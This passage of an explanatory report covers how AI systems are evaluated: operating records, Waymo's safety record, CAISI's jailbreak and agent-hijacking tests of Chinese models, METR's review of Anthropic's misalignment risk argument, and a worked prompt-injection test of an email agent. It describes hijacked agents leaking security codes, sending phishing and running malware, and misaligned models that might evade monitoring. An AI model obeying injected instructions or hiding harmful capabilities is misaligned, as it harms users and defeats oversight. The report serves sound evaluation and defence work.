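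Field tests still differ from real use. The participants followed instructions and had little at stake. A person with a nut allergy, for example, will probably read a recipe more carefully before eating the meal than before filling in a questionnaire. The tasks also stood in for more serious ones. NIST used TV spoilers to represent private or dangerous information, but nobody has shown that how well an application withholds spoilers predicts how well it withholds such information.

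ARIA isn't a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for organisations that want to plan similar evaluations.

### When operating records count as evidence

Once a product is in use, its operator collects logs, complaints and incident reports. These come from real inputs, the real system and real attackers, so they seem to avoid the problem of carrying a test result over. But operators mostly collect them to fix faults or to satisfy a regulator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such records can support a comparison between systems only if they fit the claim. The examples with the email agent are invented:

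| What may not fit | Example with the email agent |
|---|---|
| The event recorded | The firm counts complaints, but users rarely notice a leaked code |
| The exposure | One firm has 5 leaks and another has 50, but the second handled 100 times as many emails |
| The conditions of use | The records come from schools, and the claim is about banks |
| The way events enter the record | One firm logs every outgoing message, and another relies on reports from staff |
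| Control of the evidence | The developer decides which incidents count and what to compare them with |

The main example is self-driving cars. California long required companies to report "disengagements", the occasions during road tests when the automated system stopped driving. A company that tested on quiet roads could report fewer than one that tested in a city centre, even if its cars were no better. US federal crash reports can be incomplete, and several may describe the same crash. They also don't include the number of miles driven, so a larger fleet will tend to have more reports.

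Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting such data. It begins with the claim, then specifies the event, the exposure, the conditions, how the data were produced and who had access to them. The contract is still only a concept, and they haven't tried it out. They also make a practical point for anyone about to launch a product, which is that exposure may be impossible to reconstruct later if the operator doesn't record it from the start. For example, a firm that logs only suspicious emails won't know how many ordinary ones its agent handled.

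The operator still has a conflict of interest under the contract. It usually has the best data and also the most to gain from a good result. Excluding the operator would often make a good evaluation impossible, so Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication where possible.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the largest operating records of any AI system. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company reported in September that over 271 million miles, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

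The claim comes from the operator, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has also done an independent study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers, adjusting for miles driven. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that the injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the study covered only about 50 million miles.

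The average combines very different results from different cities. In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but in San Francisco it was only 35% lower. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A city considering driverless taxis should therefore look for results from similar cities.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On another freeway, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according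 to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had to halt freeway rides in California over safety problems.

The crash record is consistent with the ban. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they don't add to a count of injury crashes. But a car that drives into a road closure may seriously endanger road workers even if it doesn't hit anyone.

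The average also gives very little weight to rare situations. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and active closures are a small part of freeway driving. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs past a closure, and that the risk of an injury crash on those miles is ten times Waymo's average. In 271 million miles, the cars would have driven about 27,000 such miles and had about 0.2 injury crashes on them, too few to noticeably change the total.

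Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and in phases on public roads before it expands, but these tests didn't prevent the incidents. The DMV could respond because it kept receiving information after approving the cars and could still change the permit. Singh's bound assumes that no new information arrives after approval and that the approval can't be changed.

### What only use can reveal

For the email agent, the number of leaks to expect in a month is roughly

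N × a × s

where N is the number of emails the agent reads, a is the share that are malicious, and s is the probability that a malicious email succeeds.

A benchmark estimates s for a fixed set of attacks. The estimate applies to a particular customer only if the customer's inputs, system and attackers are similar to those in the benchmark.

In a testbed, the evaluator can vary those conditions to find out which matter. They can add the firm's own filter, increase the share of long reports or use a stronger attacker. If s hardly changes, the firm has some reason to rely on the original figure. Field testing adds requests that the evaluator wouldn't have thought of, as the meal planner's results suggest.

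None of these methods gives a, the share of emails that are malicious, because it depends on what attackers decide to do. Suppose the agent reads a million emails a month, one in 10,000 is malicious and 2% of those succeed. The firm should expect two leaks a month. If criminals learn that the agent handles payments and send ten times as many malicious emails, the firm should expect 20, even though the agent's test scores would stay the same. Only observation in use can detect that change, reveal situations that no tester included, and show whether the firm's staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

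Observing the agent in use is a poor way to measure s, however, because attacks may be rare. In a trial with 20,000 emails, the agent would receive about two malicious ones, so a trial without a leak would be almost no evidence that it resists attack. The trial would also expose the firm to real leaks. The firm therefore needs the test results to decide whether to start at all, and it can limit the damage at first by letting the agent write replies but not send them.

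## How outside evaluators check developers' claims

A firm that wants test results before installing the email agent will usually get them first from the agent's developer. The developer knows the agent best, but it also chooses the tests, the settings and which results to publish. The firm may therefore want to run its own tests or find an evaluator who gains nothing from the sale.

### Who tests, and with what access

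In its record for Dioptra, NIST lists uses for developers testing models they are building, buyers testing models before acquiring them, and auditors.

A buyer can test the agent under the buyer's own conditions, such as language, which the developer may not have considered. For example, NIST found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. However, few buyers can afford a skilled red team, whereas many can use the results of one independent evaluation.

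What an evaluator can find out depends on the access they have:

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Interface only | How the product responds to a customer or an outside attacker | Whether the model or a filter stopped an attack, and whether the developer has since changed either |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A fixed copy, including attacks that use its inner workings | How the developer's own hosted service behaves |
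| Safeguards switched off | What the model can do if the filters fail | How well the public version is protected |
| Internal records | Training, monitoring and past incidents | Anything the developer didn't record |

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim, and more isn't always better. To check a claim about attackers who can only send emails, an evaluator needs the product as customers get it. Testing the product with its filter switched off would be useful, but it would answer a different question.

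### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares them with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

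CAISI used a benchmark to test how models handle harmful requests. It sent them overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique and counted how often each model responded. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

To test for hijacking, CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated environment, the main part of a testbed. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those based on the US frontier models.

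A buyer can't judge the risk from the 12-fold ratio alone, because it could mean 1.2% against 0.1% or 60% against 5%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives absolute rates for one of the attacker's goals, sending out two-factor authentication codes. R1 tried to do this in 37% of tests, and the US models did in 4%.

The gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. But the 8% doesn't show that the US models were secure, because a common jailbreak is a static attack, and an attacker who adapted to those models might have done much better.

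Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford makes uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are worth taking seriously.

One criticism of CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is that it should have included other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, because open models generally have fewer layers of protection than proprietary ones. CAISI did include gpt-oss, whose weights are public, but one model isn't enough to tell whether the security weakness is peculiar to DeepSeek or common among open models. Anyone who wants to say that Chinese models are less secure because they are Chinese needs to know which it is, although a buyer choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-5 does not.

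Hartford also objects that outsiders can't reproduce private benchmarks. This is true, and it's the price of keeping the items out of training data.

Hartford also argues that the evaluation blurred two ways of using DeepSeek's models. The app sends users' prompts to servers in China, while people who download the weights can keep everything on their own machines. The distinction matters for privacy, but running a model locally doesn't prevent hijacking, because an email agent on the firm's own computer can still obey a malicious email and send out a code.

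The test conditions may also have differed between models. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the companies' services. That can be true only of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. The results for those two may therefore reflect filters that the DeepSeek models didn't have.

CAISI is independent of the developers, but it has interests of its own. The announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose remit, according to NIST's page of that name, includes working to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". These interests are a reason to want the settings published in detail, though not a reason to dismiss the measurements.

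### CAISI's 2026 evaluations

CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and compared its own results with the developer's claim. DeepSeek's figures put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the difference. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, which is public, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad. Contamination would produce this pattern, but DeepSeek V4 might also just be weaker at the kinds of task in the private tests.

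To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 199 points, so Opus 4.6's odds are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

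The formula gives each model a single ability score, which hides the model's strengths and weaknesses. For example, DeepSeek V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined another Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai had placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

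Z.ai had published no security figures for CAISI to check. CAISI measured security with HijackEval, a private test in which agents work with made-up emails, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, using one set of tasks to find the best attack for each situation and another to measure that attack's success. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This ranking is less certain than the first result because the tailored attacks covered only one attacker goal and one way of delivering the attack.

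The assessment also shows that the model's refusals depend heavily on the type of request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component. A developer who quoted only the first result would understate how readily the model helps attackers.

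CAISI used several kinds of access in the same assessment. It downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and reached the US models through online services. To measure ability, it used versions of the US models with their external filters off, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. To measure security, it tested the US models with the filters on, as the public would use them, while the Chinese models had no filters. The security comparison is fair for a firm that will host GLM-5.2 itself without adding protection, but not as a comparison of the models alone. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results.

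Even a well-equipped evaluator may depend on the developer for settings. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai. CAISI therefore reproduced two of Z.ai's published results before relying on its own setup.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Some claims concern events too rare or too harmful to measure with a benchmark. An outside evaluator can then examine the developer's argument instead.

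Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer didn't intend, was low as of July. It based this on eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. Others are that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen.

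METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

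So METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. If the models were safe because they couldn't do much damage, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An assessment that finds no problems is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably have passed it too. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, the evaluators thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

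Reviewers can also reject an argument without finding its conclusion false. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this claim, but that judgment doesn't establish how high the risk was.

METR later got much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

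The extra access made the review harder for others to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For the October review, Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they didn't change their conclusions.

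Readers therefore have to trust METR, and not everyone does. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

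METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties don't determine its findings, but they don't address the point about authority, which seems more serious. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Unlike a bank, though, an AI company can send its evaluators away after an unwelcome report, because the arrangement is voluntary.

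### Workado and Article 15

A regulator can act when tests contradict an advertised figure. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, a company that had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of human-written and AI-written texts.

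Workado told customers it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to work well only on academic writing. The detector might therefore have done much better on student essays than on marketing copy, and the claim would still have been misleading because it covered both.

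Workado settled the case, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could sell a 53% accurate detector if it described the product honestly.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 15 requires providers to design them for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep them performing consistently throughout their life. Providers must:

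- declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use
- make it as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies
- where it keeps learning after launch, limit the risk that its own biased outputs become its future training data
- protect it against attackers, where appropriate with measures against poisoned training data, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality

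The article sets no pass mark. Under it, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend partly on tests that have yet to be developed. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers may assess their own compliance, so this is largely first-party checking under a legal duty.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary email agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, but one that sorted job applications in a company's inbox might be.

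### NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework

Accuracy, robustness and security need different tests, and someone has to combine the results. NIST proposes a method for this in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft it released in August 2026, with comments open until October 6.

The framework's name suggests a decathlon, in which the same athlete competes in several events. The framework starts from an organisation's own objectives, and ANSI describes it as a four-stage method. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026), each assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that collect performance data in several areas of measurement, called "blocks".

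For the email agent, the objective might be to decide whether a firm can let it send messages without review. The events could be a benchmark run, a red-team exercise and a trial in the office. The tools could include a simulated mailbox and a program that checks where each message went. The blocks might be how useful the agent is, how well it resists hijacking and how well staff catch mistakes.

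A firm shouldn't average an agent's scores across different blocks of tests, because a high score in one block can make up for a low score in another. For example, an agent with 98 out of 100 for usefulness and 60 for security would have the same average as one with 79 for both. The firm can avoid this by setting a minimum score for each block.

### A combined check of the email agent

The testable claim was that version 3 of the email agent sends a security code to an outsider in fewer than 1% of attacked tasks, even if the attacker may try ten wordings for each. An independent laboratory could check it as follows:

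1. Before testing, the laboratory writes down the claim, the kinds of task it covers and the rule for passing. It also gets a contract that lets it publish the result even if the developer dislikes it.
2. It obtains the agent as customers will use it, along with a copy whose filter it can switch off. It then reproduces one of the developer's own results to make sure that it has set up the agent correctly.
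3. It runs a benchmark of 300 tasks with known attacks, and the same tasks without attacks to see whether the agent is useful. It also asks the agent openly, as its user, to send a code to an outside address. An agent that can't do this would pass for the wrong reason.
4. If the agent leaks codes in, say, 20 of the 300 attacked tasks, the claim is almost certainly false and the laboratory can stop. Otherwise, it moves to a simulated mailbox, where red teamers and an attacking program revise their emails on practice tasks. They first confirm that their methods work on an older agent known to leak codes.
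5. The laboratory fixes the best attacking method and runs it on new tasks, with up to ten wordings for each. A program checks whether the code reached an outside address.
6. It changes one condition at a time in the mailbox, for example by switching off the filter or moving the attack into an attachment.
7. The firm tries the agent in its own office, at first letting it write replies but not send them. It compares the real emails with the test emails and practises responding to an alarm.

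A clean run of 299 tasks would support the claim, but the fifth step needs more. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, which easily meets the claim, would get through 299 tasks without a leak only 22% of the time. The laboratory can be fairer to the developer by running more tasks and allowing some leaks:

| Leaks allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
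| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
| 12 | 1,950 | 82% |

In each row, an agent with a true rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of passing. The laboratory has to choose a row in advance. If it started with 299 tasks and added more until the agent passed, a bad agent would have several chances to pass by luck.

Suppose the laboratory chooses 1,950 tasks and the agent leaks a code in nine of them. The rate is about 0.46% and the upper limit is about 0.8%, so the agent passes. With the filter off, it leaks codes in 24 of 200 tasks, or 12%. The claim is therefore true of the agent with its filter, which provides much of the protection. The laboratory should name the filter's version in its report, because a customer who replaces the filter can't rely on the result.

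The firm might still reject the agent as unsuitable, even if the developer's claim is true of the tasks it covered. If half of the firm's real emails in the office trial contain attachments, and attacks in attachments succeeded 5% of the time in step six, the firm's own rate of successful attacks would be at least 2.5%.

If the firm goes ahead, the result expires after six months under the terms of the claim, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the filter. The laboratory can then reuse the mailbox and the scoring program, but it needs new tasks and should let its attackers start again. An attack that failed against version 3 may work on version 4, and the attackers will probably have better models to help them by then.
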